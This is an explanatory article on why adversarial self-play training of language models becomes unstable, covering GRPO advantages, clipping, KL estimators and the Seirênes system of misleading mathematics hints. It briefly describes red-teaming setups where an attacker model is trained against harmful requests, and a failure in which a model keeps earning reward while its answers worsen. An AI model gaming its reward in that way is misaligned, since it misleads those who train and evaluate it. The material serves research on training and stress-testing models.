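# Instability in adversarial self-play training of language models

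## How the two roles are trained and what the monitoring numbers mean

Adversarial self-play trains a language model by reinforcement learning on challenges the model itself generates. One role writes problems, misleading hints or attacks, and another tries to handle them. Both learn from scores computed during training, so nobody has to write harder exercises as the model improves. The idea goes back to game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which improved by playing against themselves. In 2025 and 2026 researchers applied it to language models, mainly for mathematics, programming and safety testing.

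Long adversarial self-play runs often go wrong. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, name three ways: the training signal vanishes, the adversary collapses, or repeated updates produce large spikes in the gradient and in KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, study a fourth, in which the model keeps earning reward while its answers get worse. People who run such training watch a few logged numbers for early signs of trouble. Most of these numbers are averages over many tokens, and some stay at values that look healthy for reasons unrelated to how well the run is going.

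### One step of the loop

In the setup of Pu and colleagues, one role, the proposer, writes a short Python program and an input for it. An interpreter runs the program and records the true output. A filter then admits the task to the training pool or rejects it. The other role, the reasoner, is given an admitted program and its input and writes 16 complete responses, called rollouts, each predicting what the program will print. In the basic version, a rollout scores 1 if its prediction matches the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise.

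The reasoner makes eight fresh attempts at the task, and the proposer's score is one minus the share of correct attempts. A task that the reasoner always solves scores 0 and one that it never solves scores 1, so the score rewards impossible tasks as well as hard ones. Finally, the training software uses all the scores to update the model's weights before the next step.

An adversary in the narrower sense leaves the problem unchanged and alters the context around it. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, the problems and their answers come from existing mathematics datasets. The reasoner first writes eight answers to the plain question. The adversary then writes two misleading hints, and the reasoner writes eight more answers under each hint, for a total of 26 rollouts per question. The adversary's reward for a hint is the drop in the reasoner's success rate. If the reasoner gets 7 of 8 right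 without the hint and 3 of 8 with it, the hint earns 0.5. If the reasoner gets only 1 of 8 right without a hint, no hint can earn more than 0.125, because the success rate can't fall below zero. This kind of adversary can't make the reference answers wrong, whereas a proposer can write a problem that is ambiguous or has no answer, but it does need someone to supply the problems.

Both systems use a single model for the two roles, and the prompt determines which role it plays. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses a separate model for each role. The attacker is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the defender is a smaller Phi model, and a third model judges whether each attack succeeded. In every iteration the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and the judge's verdict is its only reward. The defender trains by a different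 method, on pairs of good and bad replies, after every second attacker update.

Whether the two roles share weights affects how to read the logs. With separate weights, an experimenter can freeze one role and watch the other, as Tava does in one arm of the study. With shared weights, every update for the adversary also changes the reasoner, so the curve for either role reflects updates made for both.

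### From scores to updates

The oldest recipe for learning from scores is REINFORCE. For a prompt x and a sampled response y with reward R, it follows the gradient

E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where π, the policy, is the model regarded as a probability distribution over responses, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E is the average over sampled responses. Responses with a positive reward become more likely, in proportion to the reward. The estimate is noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline from the reward first. The difference is the advantage: how much better a rollout scored than expected.

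For the reasoner, all three groups of researchers, or rather the two with a reasoner, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Tava uses it for the attacker. GRPO takes its baseline from the other rollouts for the same prompt. With G rollouts and rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + η)

where std is the standard deviation within the group and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose 6 of 8 answers are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Every token of a response carries the same advantage, including the sound opening steps of an answer that went wrong at the end. Implementations differ over the division. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training library, lets users switch it off, because scaling by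 the standard deviation may weight questions unevenly according to their difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues instead use a REINFORCE-style update for their adversary, weighted by the drop in the reasoner's success rate. They do this to avoid sampling many hints. A small sample would be a problem for GRPO, because with two hints per question it would return +1 and −1 whatever the size of the gap between them. Hints that lowered the success rate by 0.5 and 0.375 would get the same values as hints that lowered it by 0.5 and 0.

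The advantages then enter the objective that the optimizer maximizes:

J = average over rollouts and tokens of [ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ] − β · KL

Here ρ is the importance ratio, a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The two policies can differ because generating rollouts is slow, so many systems take several optimizer steps on one batch, and the policy changes after the first step. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint; ε is commonly 0.2, which gives 0.8 to 1.2. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes distance from a fixed reference model.

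### When every rollout scores the same

If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The group takes as much computing time as any other, but the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. For G independent rollouts with success probability p, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

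| Success rate | Identical rewards, 8 rollouts | Identical rewards, 16 rollouts | Groups with a signal, of 256 (8 rollouts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 254 |
| 80% | 17% | 3% | 213 |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 146 |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 86 |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 20 |

A success rate of 5% gives the same shares as 95%. However, the average success rate over a pool of problems can hide the damage. If the reasoner always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, the average is 50%, but the pool yields no signal.

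At a 99% success rate, nearly all surviving groups contain exactly one failure. With eight rollouts, that failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38; with sixteen, the failure gets −3.87. So as the reasoner improves, the update depends on fewer failed responses, each with a larger negative weight. If the grader misread a correct answer and marked it as a failure, the update strongly discourages a correct answer.

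This arithmetic is the strongest argument for having an adversary. A hint that lowers the success rate from 95% to 80% cuts the share of groups with zero advantage from 66% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues also discard these groups and hold the rest in a queue until 128 have accumulated. This keeps the number of useful groups per update constant, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to find them. At 99% success, the reasoner would have to attempt about 1,660 problems to fill the queue once.

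Hugging Face's library logs the share of samples whose group has no spread in reward. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a guide for training image-generating models with a relative of GRPO, treats a persistent value above 0.5 as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen difficulty. With right-or-wrong rewards and eight rollouts, a value of 0.5 corresponds to a success rate of about 92% or 8%. The guide adds that the average spread within groups usually declines before the share of groups with no spread jumps, so the average spread is the better early warning.

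A high share of dead groups can mean that the reasoner has mastered the material, that the material is too hard for it, or that the grader is broken. Under an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the model's own outputs, it can also mean that the model's answers all agree. In one variant, Pu and colleagues score each of the 16 answers by the share of the group that agrees with it. Once all 16 agree, every answer earns the maximum reward and the gradient vanishes, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. A low share of dead groups shows only that rewards differ within most groups, and they may differ for bad reasons, such as a program whose output changes from run to run.

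### What clipping stops and what it lets through

The minimum in the objective selects whichever of the two terms is smaller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains the choice as pessimism: once a token's probability has moved far enough in the direction that its advantage favors, the objective gives no further credit, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, for moving it further. Movement in the opposite direction meets no clipping. Four cases follow, which Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, set out in a grid. With ε at 0.2:

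| Advantage | Ratio | Term in the objective | Gradient from the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2 × A | None |
| Positive | Below 0.8 | ρ × A | Present, weight never above A |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8 × A | None |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | ρ × A | Present, weight without limit |

For a token with a ratio of 10 and an advantage of −1, the unclipped term is 10 × −1 = −10 and the clipped term is 1.2 × −1 = −1.2. The minimum is −10, so clipping at 0.2 has no effect, and the token's gradient is weighted ten times as heavily as it was when the ratio was 1. If the advantage were +1, the minimum would be the clipped term, 1.2, and the token would contribute no gradient.

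A token from a failed response can become ten times more likely if its original probability is small. It can go from 0.001 to 0.01 because other responses in the batch raised the probability of similar text or, where the roles share weights, because of an update for the other role. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), on training agents that browse the web, points out that a single token with a low probability at sampling time can therefore make its term of the objective arbitrarily negative. The resulting update is in a sensible direction, since it reverses a rise in the probability of a token with a negative advantage, but nothing limits its size. *KLip-PPO* (2026) accordingly describes clipping as a one-sided trust region.

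Liu and Chen argue that GRPO is more exposed to this problem than PPO, the older method whose clipping it adopted. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, so a useful token rarely gets a large negative advantage. GRPO assigns the same negative advantage to every token of a failed answer. They trained Qwen3 models with a version of GRPO that limits all four cases, and measured the share of competition problems that a model solves at least once in 64 tries. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this was 53.3% before training, 49.7% after GRPO and 55.3% after their version. But DAPO, a GRPO variant that does not close this gap, also reached 55.3%. Closing the gap looks like one way to avoid the loss, but the comparison does not establish that the gap alone caused it.

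A common fix, dual clipping, puts a floor of c × A under the term when the advantage is negative. With the usual c of 3, the token above contributes −3 instead of −10. It then contributes no gradient, so its own term does nothing to reverse the tenfold rise. Dual clipping therefore bounds the ratio in the loss but not the policy's actual ratio, a limitation Liu and Chen also stress for their own method.

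Ordinary clipping also fails to keep the ratios within the clip range. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) tracked the ratios while training a simulated four-legged robot with a clip range of 0.1, which nominally limits them to between 0.9 and 1.1. They ranged from about 0.007 to about 4.48, and the spread depended heavily on how many passes the optimizer made over each batch. In a language model, a clipped token contributes no gradient, but updates from other tokens still change the shared weights and can move its ratio further out of range.

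The clip fraction is the share of tokens for which the clipped term is active. A high clip fraction means that many tokens have reached the limit and dropped out of the update, usually because of large steps, many steps per batch or old rollouts, though the run may still be fine. A low clip fraction is harder to interpret. When each batch gets a single on-policy step, the updating and generating policies are the same, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the clip fraction is zero. Small differences between generation and training software can still move the ratios off 1. A single step is the default in Hugging Face's library, whose manual notes that the clipped objective then reduces to the plain one. A related page, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, likewise notes that a method that redefines the ratio has an effect only when training goes slightly off-policy. The clip fraction also excludes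 the dangerous case of a negative advantage with a high ratio, such as a token with advantage −1 and ratio 10, because the objective does not clip it.

Some software also logs the mean ratio. According to a Hugging Face logging guide, it should stay around 1.0, and values such as 2.0 or 0.1 mean the changes are too drastic. One token at ratio 10 among a thousand at ratio 1 gives a mean of only 1.009, so the maximum is more useful when it is logged.

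### Two KL readings and one formula

The KL divergence from distribution p to distribution q is the sum over all outcomes of p · log(p/q). It is zero when the two are equal and has no upper limit. Training logs use the name for two different quantities. Update KL measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that generated the batch. Reference KL measures how far it has moved from a fixed model, usually the starting point. The Hugging Face library logs reference KL only when the penalty weight β is above zero, and the default is zero, so many runs have no reference KL curve.

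Nobody can sum over every possible response, so software estimates KL from the tokens it has sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. The simplest is the log of the current probability over the reference probability. It is correct on average but comes out negative for about half of the samples, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that even its average over a sample can be negative, which true KL never is. A second estimator, half the square of that log ratio, is steadier but biased. The third has become standard in GRPO:

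e^d − d − 1, where d = log(reference probability / current probability)

The estimate e^d − 1 − d is never negative, because e^d is at least 1 + d for every d. It has the right average because e^d averages exactly 1 over tokens sampled from the current policy, so adding e^d − 1 to the simple estimator changes its noise but not its mean. For two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005, Schulman found that the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the simple estimator and 1.42 times for this one.

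The formula gives a larger value when the current policy lowers a token's probability than when it raises it by the same factor. If the current policy gives a token ten times the reference probability, the term is 1.4; if it gives a tenth, the term is 6.7. For a factor of a thousand, the figures are 5.9 and 992. One token with a thousandth of its reference probability can thus raise the average over 10,000 tokens by 0.1. Such tokens hardly ever appear in fresh samples from the current policy, because it gives them so little probability, but they do appear when software scores text that an earlier policy wrote. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the manual page for one implementation, warns that on such text the result is still a non-negative measure of difference but no longer estimates either direction of KL. A spike may therefore come from a policy that has changed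 throughout or from a few tokens in old text, and the average alone cannot show which.

*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) observes that a small KL does not bound every probability ratio, so a low reading can miss a large change in a single token's probability. If one token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand and all others shrink slightly to compensate, the KL is about 0.006, but the ratio for that token is 1,000. A sampled estimate would register the change only when that token came up, about once in a thousand draws.

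Many small updates can also add up to a large change in the policy. For nearby policies, KL grows with the square of the distance, which follows from the expansion Schulman uses. After a hundred updates with an update KL of 0.00001 each, the policy would be at a KL of about 0.001 from its start if the updates' directions were unrelated, and about 0.1 if they all pointed the same way. The update KL curve would look identical in both cases. When KL is very small, rounding error can dominate the measurement. Amos shows that standard formulas lose accuracy when two distributions nearly coincide, and that lower-precision arithmetic makes this worse, although the examples don't test the effect on training.

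A high reference KL is not evidence of damage, because a long and successful run should end far from its starting point. A low value means the model still resembles its starting point on the sampled text, but the model may or may not have learned much.

### Gradient norm and entropy

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector at an optimizer step, normally logged before any clipping. A sudden high value can come from a single token with a large ratio and a negative advantage, a reference penalty on an abandoned token, or many ordinary contributions that point in the same direction. A low value is equally consistent with a converged model, a vanished signal, or a batch whose contributions cancel, so it helps to read the norm alongside the share of dead groups.

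Policy entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. For one token position it is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, which is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens split it evenly. Entropy falls as a reasoner becomes sure of correct methods, but also as it settles on one habitual phrase. Liu and Chen connect low entropy under GRPO with the loss of alternative solution paths. High entropy allows exploration, but it can also produce gibberish. Because entropy is measured per token, it can also be high when an adversary writes the same trap in a hundred different wordings, which gives the reasoner nothing new to learn.

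### Four limits on the size of an update

Training recipes contain up to four brakes, and each of them acts on a different quantity.

The learning rate scales each change to the weights. Zhang and colleagues use 0.000001. Tava uses 0.0002 for the attacker after a short warm-up, but trains only a small set of added weights, so the two rates are not directly comparable. A small change to the weights can still change the model's probabilities a lot, and the learning rate does not limit the total change over thousands of steps.

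Gradient-norm clipping shortens the gradient vector when it exceeds a set length, 1.0 in Tava's recipe, without changing its direction. If one token has driven the norm to 500, clipping divides the other tokens' contributions by 500 too, so the step has a normal length but its direction is almost entirely determined by that one token. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so after a stretch of very small gradients, even a small gradient can cause a full-sized step. Amos cites an experiment in which Adam amplified rounding errors and moved a student model away from a teacher that it had matched exactly. The experiment does not establish whether this matters in self-play, where gradients also become very small when the training signal vanishes.

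Once a token's probability ratio passes the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favors, ratio clipping removes the gradient that would push it further. Clipping does not apply when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, and ratios can still move outside the clipping interval.

The KL penalty is the only constraint tied to a fixed point, and it is a soft one. Tava's recipe uses the lopsided formula above with a weight β of 0.005. The derivative of that formula with respect to the log of the current probability is 1 − e^d. For a token whose probability has risen far above the reference, the derivative approaches 1, so the weighted penalty contributes at most 0.005 to the gradient, against an advantage that is typically around 1. For a token whose probability has collapsed, the derivative grows in magnitude without limit, so the penalty can itself produce a very large gradient.

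An estimator that measures KL well can still fail to limit it, because the penalty's effect also depends on where it enters the computation. Software can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, where it is treated as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics, using the simple estimator and the e^d − d − 1 estimator in each position. Only the simple estimator in the reward gives a correct gradient on average, and training with it was stable. In the loss, the simple estimator has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy, and training was unstable at several penalty weights. The e^d − d − 1 estimator led to collapse in the reward but was stable in the loss, where GRPO puts it, despite a biased gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient*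 (2026) shows that in the loss it follows the gradient of KL in the opposite direction, from the reference to the current policy.

Zhang and colleagues set β to zero and rely on a very low learning rate, clipping between 0.8 and 1.28, and a rule that discards rollouts more than three optimizer steps old. Tava's attacker was trained with these three kinds of safeguard and a nonzero β, but its logs still contain sharp spikes in both KL and gradient norm.

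## Seirênes, an adversary and a reasoner trained for 2,100 updates

Seirênes, a system by Zhang and colleagues, trains a model against misleading hints. In the longest reported run, one 7-billion-parameter model went through about 2,100 updates without a large spike in KL or gradient norm. The model kept getting better at mathematics, and the hints kept lowering its scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability to the way they reward the adversary. Their logs are good evidence that the run was stable but weak evidence for that explanation, because several other safeguards were also active and nobody has switched them off one by one.

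### Three stages for every problem

For each problem, the model writes eight answers without a hint, then two hints, and then eight more answers using each hint. The share of correct answers among the first eight, p, measures how hard the problem currently is for the model.

In the second stage, the same model is prompted instead to act as an adversarial mathematics tutor. It must write a short, problem-specific hint that mixes true observations with a push toward a believable wrong approach. The hint must not give away the answer or contain anything blatantly false.

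In the third stage, the reasoner's prompt introduces the hint as something that may or may not help. A checker compares every answer with the original reference answer.

One published hint is for finding the smallest value of x² + 16y² when 3x + 4y = 10. It starts correctly with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality but then bounds (3x + 4y)² by (x² + 16y²)(3² + 4²), which gives a minimum of 4. The last factor should be 3² + 1², because 16y² already contains the 4, and the true minimum is 10. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 10 without the hint and 4 with it. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of hints and found that most began with a valid step and then made an unjustified leap. The prompt requires hints to be plausible, but the reward depends only on the reasoner's answers, so a nonsensical hint that derailed the reasoner would earn just as much.

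### What a hint can earn

The adversary's reward for a hint h on a problem q is

R(q, h) = p(q) − p(q, h)

where p(q) is the share of right answers without the hint and p(q, h) the share with it. The second share lies between 0 and 1. If every hinted answer is wrong, the reward is p(q), its maximum. If every hinted answer is right, the reward is p(q) − 1, or −(1 − p(q)), its minimum.

| Problem | Right without hint | Lowest reward | Highest reward | Standard deviation for a hint with no effect |
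|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 of 8 | −0.875 | +0.125 | 0.17 |
| Middling | 4 of 8 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Easy | 7 of 8 | −0.125 | +0.875 | 0.17 |

A hint that cuts the number of right answers from 7 to 2 on the easy problem scores 0.625. A hint that cuts it from 4 to 2 on the medium problem scores 0.25. A hint that accidentally helps on the hard problem, raising the number from 1 to 4, scores −0.375.

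Zhang and colleagues argue that this range prevents two familiar failures. The adversary can't earn large rewards by attacking problems that the reasoner fails anyway, because large positive rewards occur only where the reasoner succeeds alone and fails with the hint. When the reasoner solves an easy problem both with and without the hint, the reward is close to zero, so the adversary doesn't accumulate heavy penalties against a strong reasoner.

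The formula equals [1 − p(q, h)] − [1 − p(q)], the reasoner's failure rate with the hint minus its failure rate without it. The second term doesn't depend on which hint the adversary wrote, so it is a REINFORCE baseline. Subtracting it reduces noise and barely changes the average gradient. It would not change the average at all if the loss didn't also divide by the length of the hint. So on average, the updates push the adversary in nearly the same direction as if its reward were just the reasoner's failure rate.

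Subtracting the clean failure rate is still useful because it reduces noise. On a problem the reasoner always fails, a plain failure-rate reward would give every hint a score of 1, and each update would reinforce whatever the adversary happened to write. With the subtraction, those hints score about 0. Any sensible baseline has this benefit, though, and subtracting the average score of many hints for the same problem would have a similar effect.

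The reward is still quite noisy. The share of right answers among eight independent attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/8, which is 1/32 when p is one half. The reward is the difference between two such shares, so when both rates are near one half, its variance is about 1/16 and its standard deviation is about 0.25. A hint that does nothing will often receive +0.25 or −0.25. The two hints for a problem also share the same eight clean answers, so a lucky set of clean answers makes both hints look effective. Averaging over eight answers does steady the reward, as Zhang and colleagues point out, since the standard deviation would be 0.71 with one answer on each side. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 200 answers on each side.

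The effects the adversary has to detect are much smaller than this noise. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average drop in success across a batch was between 3 and 4 percentage points in the median step, while the noise for a single hint had a standard deviation of up to 25 points. Some hints surely do far more damage than average, but the adversary can learn from such rewards only because the noise averages out over the hundreds of hints in each update and over many updates.

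### Three queues feeding one model

A batch of 256 problems produces 6,656 responses, which are split into three streams: clean answers, hints, and answers given a hint. Each stream discards responses with zero advantage, stores the rest in its own queue, and triggers an update when the queue holds enough. A clean update uses 128 problems with eight answers each, a hinted update uses 128 problem-hint pairs with eight answers each, and an adversary update uses 256 hints. All three types of update change the weights of the same model.

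The fixed sizes matter for stability: when fewer groups carry a signal, updates become rarer instead of noisier.

The filter is less effective for the adversary. On a problem of medium difficulty, about one in five hints with no effect score exactly zero because the clean and hinted counts match by chance. The other four in five stay in the update with rewards determined entirely by chance.

Groups left over after an update wait in a queue for the next one, and sampling for a stream pauses when its queue is full. Other updates change the model while these groups wait, so a group can be at most three optimizer steps old. If every update call counts toward that limit, the limit is tight, because three steps are only one round of the three streams.

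This bound matters especially for the hints. The two reasoner streams use the clipped GRPO objective, but the adversary's loss has no importance ratio or clipping, so a hint from three steps ago counts as if the current model had written it.

Finally, the system removes a problem from the active pool once the reasoner gets all eight clean answers and all the hinted answers right in a single step. In the run with the 4-billion-parameter model, which started with 6,853 problems, 20% had been removed by step 50, 40% by step 100 and 52% by step 206. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this saved at most about a third of the computation.

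To check that problems weren't retired too early, Seirênes gave the model eight new attempts at each retired problem, and 98.9% of those attempts were correct. The figure was 95.5% under a laxer rule, which retired problems after eight right answers without hints. Seirênes takes the difference as a sign that hints make a better test of mastery, but some of it must come from the number of right answers required. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, it has a 43% chance of getting it right eight times in a row and an 8% chance of getting it right 24 times in a row, even if the hints have no effect.

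The formal definition of mastery also has a gap. It considers only hinted groups that survived the zero-advantage filter, which removes any group whose eight answers are all right or all wrong. Read literally, the definition would retire a problem with perfect clean answers even if both hints made the reasoner fail every time, though the adversary should keep such a problem. The code may well handle this case better. The audit couldn't have caught the mistake, since it used only clean attempts.

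### The extended run

Zhang and colleagues' main results come from runs of about 200 rounds of data collection. To look for slow failures, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for roughly three times as long, with 699 main updates and about 2,100 update calls across the three streams.

| Stream | Highest update KL | Average clip fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answers | 0.0029 | 0.058% |
| Hints | 0.0014 | No clipping in this loss |
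| Answers given a hint | 0.0019 | 0.074% |

Gradient norms stayed below 0.85 in every stream. Tava's attacker training clips gradients when their norm exceeds 1.0, so the same threshold would have had no effect here.

These KL values are small. For a token with two equally likely continuations, a KL of 0.0029 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 54%. The run did have jumps in KL, but they were harmless at this scale. In each stream, 95% of the readings were below 0.00027, and the highest reading for clean answers was more than ten times that.

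The low clip fractions are weak evidence that training was stable. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and data at most three steps old, hardly any token's probability would change by 20%, whether training was going well or badly. The KL penalty was off, so the published diagnostics don't include the distance from the starting model, and the total change over the 2,100 steps is unknown.

Accuracy on the 2025 and 2026 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose over the extended run, which is evidence that the run was useful as well as stable. The average reward for clean answers also stayed above the average for hinted answers throughout. Zhang and colleagues read this gap as a sign that the adversary kept finding misleading contexts that worked on the current reasoner. The gap shows that hints continued to hurt, but it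 isn't evidence that the adversary was learning, because fixed hints also produce a gap, as the comparison below shows.

Entropy was higher for the adversary than for either kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to continued exploration of diverse strategies, since there are many more ways to be plausibly wrong than to be right. But one would expect the difference in any case, because a solution to a contest problem has to follow the mathematics, while a hint is a few sentences of loose prose. The diagnostics don't include a count of distinct kinds of trap early and late in the run, which would show whether the adversary kept varying its tricks or only their wording.

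Another test used the trained 4-billion-parameter adversary to write one hint per problem for two much stronger models. Over seven benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 39.6% to 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 78.4% to 73.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. So the hints exploit more than the quirks of the reasoner the adversary trained against. It is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the training, because the test had no matching set of hints from the model before training.

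### Hints that stay fixed

To test whether the reasoner would learn to ignore hints that did not change, Zhang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with two sets of hints written before training began. The untrained model wrote one set, using the same adversarial prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the other. Both sets helped somewhat, but both runs leveled off below the run with an evolving adversary, which raised the average over the seven benchmarks from 47.8% to 58.0%.

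They also logged the attack strength at every step. This is the average clean success rate minus the average hinted success rate in that step's batch. They called an attack strong if this difference exceeded 5 percentage points.

| Source of hints | Strong steps, 1–103 | Strong steps, 104–206 | Longest unbroken streak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, fixed | 8.7% | 3.9% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fixed | 3.9% | 1.0% | 1 |
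| Evolving adversary | 18.4% | 20.4% | 11 |

Fixed hints became much less effective, as one would expect if the reasoner learned to get around them. The evolving adversary's pressure can fairly be called "sustained", but these figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that it strengthened. 18.4% of 103 steps is 19 steps and 20.4% is 21, a difference well within chance.

The streaks are more informative than the totals. Random variation in the sampled answers can move the batch average by a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points, so when the true drop is 3 points, the measured drop will occasionally exceed 5 for a single step. That would explain the scattered strong steps under fixed hints, but not eleven in a row. During that stretch, the adversary had a real advantage, which ended when the reasoner recovered or the mix of problems changed. Attack strength therefore seems to have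 risen and fallen repeatedly, even in a run whose KL and gradient curves looked steady.

Gemini's hints were the weakest attacks, although Gemini was by far the strongest model involved. A model's own hints are presumably better matched to the mistakes it tends to make.

The comparison leaves two alternative explanations open, one of which is the retirement of mastered problems. These problems have almost no gap between clean and hinted success, so removing them raises the average gap among those that remain, and half the pool had been retired by the end of training. If the runs with fixed hints kept their mastered problems, part of the difference between the runs comes from the change in the pool, not from the hints.

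An evolving adversary also differs from a fixed set of hints in two ways. It learns, and it writes new hints each time a problem comes up again. An additional run with fresh hints from a frozen copy of the untrained model would separate the effects of the two. Without that run, the experiment supports using changing hints over fixed ones, and gives somewhat weaker support for training the adversary.

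### What else could have kept the run stable

Zhang and colleagues write that the reward prevents common failures "without resorting to hand-tuned curricula or auxiliary stabilization tricks." This is a reasonable description of the reward formula, which has no adjustable constants, but it is hard to accept as a description of the whole system. The system also used a very low learning rate, clipping for the reasoner, a filter for dead groups, fixed-size queues, a three-step age limit and the retirement of mastered problems. Before training, Zhang and colleagues also ran each model eight times on every candidate problem and selected a set balanced by difficulty. This selection serves some of the same purpose as a curriculum, though it isn't strictly one because it didn't change during training. It ensures that the run starts with plenty of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

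Another safeguard, perhaps the most important, is that the reference answers come from outside the model and the adversary can't alter them. The reasoner also trains on plain problems throughout, so ordinary reinforcement learning would continue even if the adversary were useless.

Zhang and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the reward in their experiments. They varied the number of hints, compared fixed with evolving hints, audited the retirement rule and compared their method with ordinary training on the same computing budget, but they used the same reward formula throughout. They list alternative adversary rewards as future work. Outsiders couldn't easily test other rewards either, because in May 2026 their public code repository held software for running and grading benchmarks and listed training code only as an item under release status.

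The extended experiment also has no control run. In the shorter runs, DAPO, which has no adversary, improved all three models under the same budget, by 3.4 to 4.3 points on average, compared with 7.2 to 10.2 for Seirênes. These results are good evidence for training on hints but not for any difference in stability, because DAPO didn't collapse in the shorter runs either. It is unknown whether DAPO would have collapsed within 699 main updates.

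Research on training with a single role suggests that a low learning rate and a tight limit on the age of rollouts helped keep Seirênes stable. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small Llama models on rollouts from an older copy of the policy, which they refreshed every S updates. Whether a run collapsed depended approximately on S multiplied by the learning rate, so doubling S roughly halved the highest safe learning rate.

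Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, reached a similar condition from theory. They treat the average reward as a weight on a spring, with friction. Momentum in the optimizer adds inertia, and old data remove friction. The motion becomes unstable when

K · η · L > 1 − μ

where η is the learning rate, L the number of steps between refreshes of the sampling policy, μ the optimizer's momentum, and K the stiffness of the spring, meaning how strongly the reward returns to its resting level. They confirmed the threshold only in a simplified choice problem where their assumptions hold exactly. Their language-model runs were all far on the stable side. Still, the product of learning rate and data age turns up in both the theory and the Llama experiments, with no adversary in either.

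The learning rate also affects the other curves. In a test of PPO on a language model, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that a higher rate brought faster gains, larger fluctuations in accuracy and a quicker fall in entropy. A low rate would produce several of the signs of healthy training in the Seirênes logs even without a well-designed adversary.

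A low learning rate can also postpone a collapse without preventing it. Among the runs that collapsed, Song and colleagues found that the number of updates before collapse was roughly proportional to one over the learning rate, so a run at a third of the rate lasted about three times as many updates. They warn that a longer period of rising reward does not prove that an instability has gone. The 2,100 updates of Seirênes at 0.000001 are less impressive than they sound, because they cover the same cumulative learning rate as 700 updates at 0.000003. This doesn't imply that Seirênes was heading for a collapse, since the point of collapse depends on the model and the setup.

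A training run can look stable for hundreds of steps and then collapse. *RLoop* (2025) reports an ordinary run without an adversary in which the gradient norm stayed manageable for about 600 steps, then rose sharply past 50, and training collapsed near step 750. *RLoop* attributes this to over-optimization on a fixed dataset, after about 45 passes through it. If that is right, changing hints could protect a run by giving the model new text to respond to, although the clean stream in Seirênes still returns to the same problems. The adversary would then contribute to stability through the variety of its hints, not through the formula for their reward.

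Two runs that need fairly little compute would test the paper's explanation. The first would keep every setting but replace the reward with the plain failure rate under the hint. If the reward formula keeps training stable, this run should deteriorate. The second would keep the formula and triple the learning rate. If training remained stable, that would be much stronger evidence for the reward design than a longer run at the original rate.

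### An adversary that won 13% of its games

Zhang and colleagues designed their reward to avoid an outmatched adversary, a problem that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encountered in *SPC*, in a game between two separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The adversary rewrites a correct step from a solution to a mathematics problem as a subtly wrong one. Its opponent, a critic, judges whether steps are correct.

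An altered step enters the game only if another model, trying to finish the solution, succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The adversary then gets +1 and the critic −1 if the critic misses the error, and the signs are reversed if the critic spots it.

Training proceeded in rounds, with a new set of games before each. The first round raised the critic's score on ProcessBench, a set of human-labeled solution steps, from 70.8% to 76.8%. The new adversary beat the new critic in only 13.2% of games, and when Chen and colleagues trained the critic further on data that included those games, its score fell to 72.0%. They then matched the new adversary against the original critic, and the adversary won 32.5% of the games. A critic trained on those games and the first round's games reached 77.7%.

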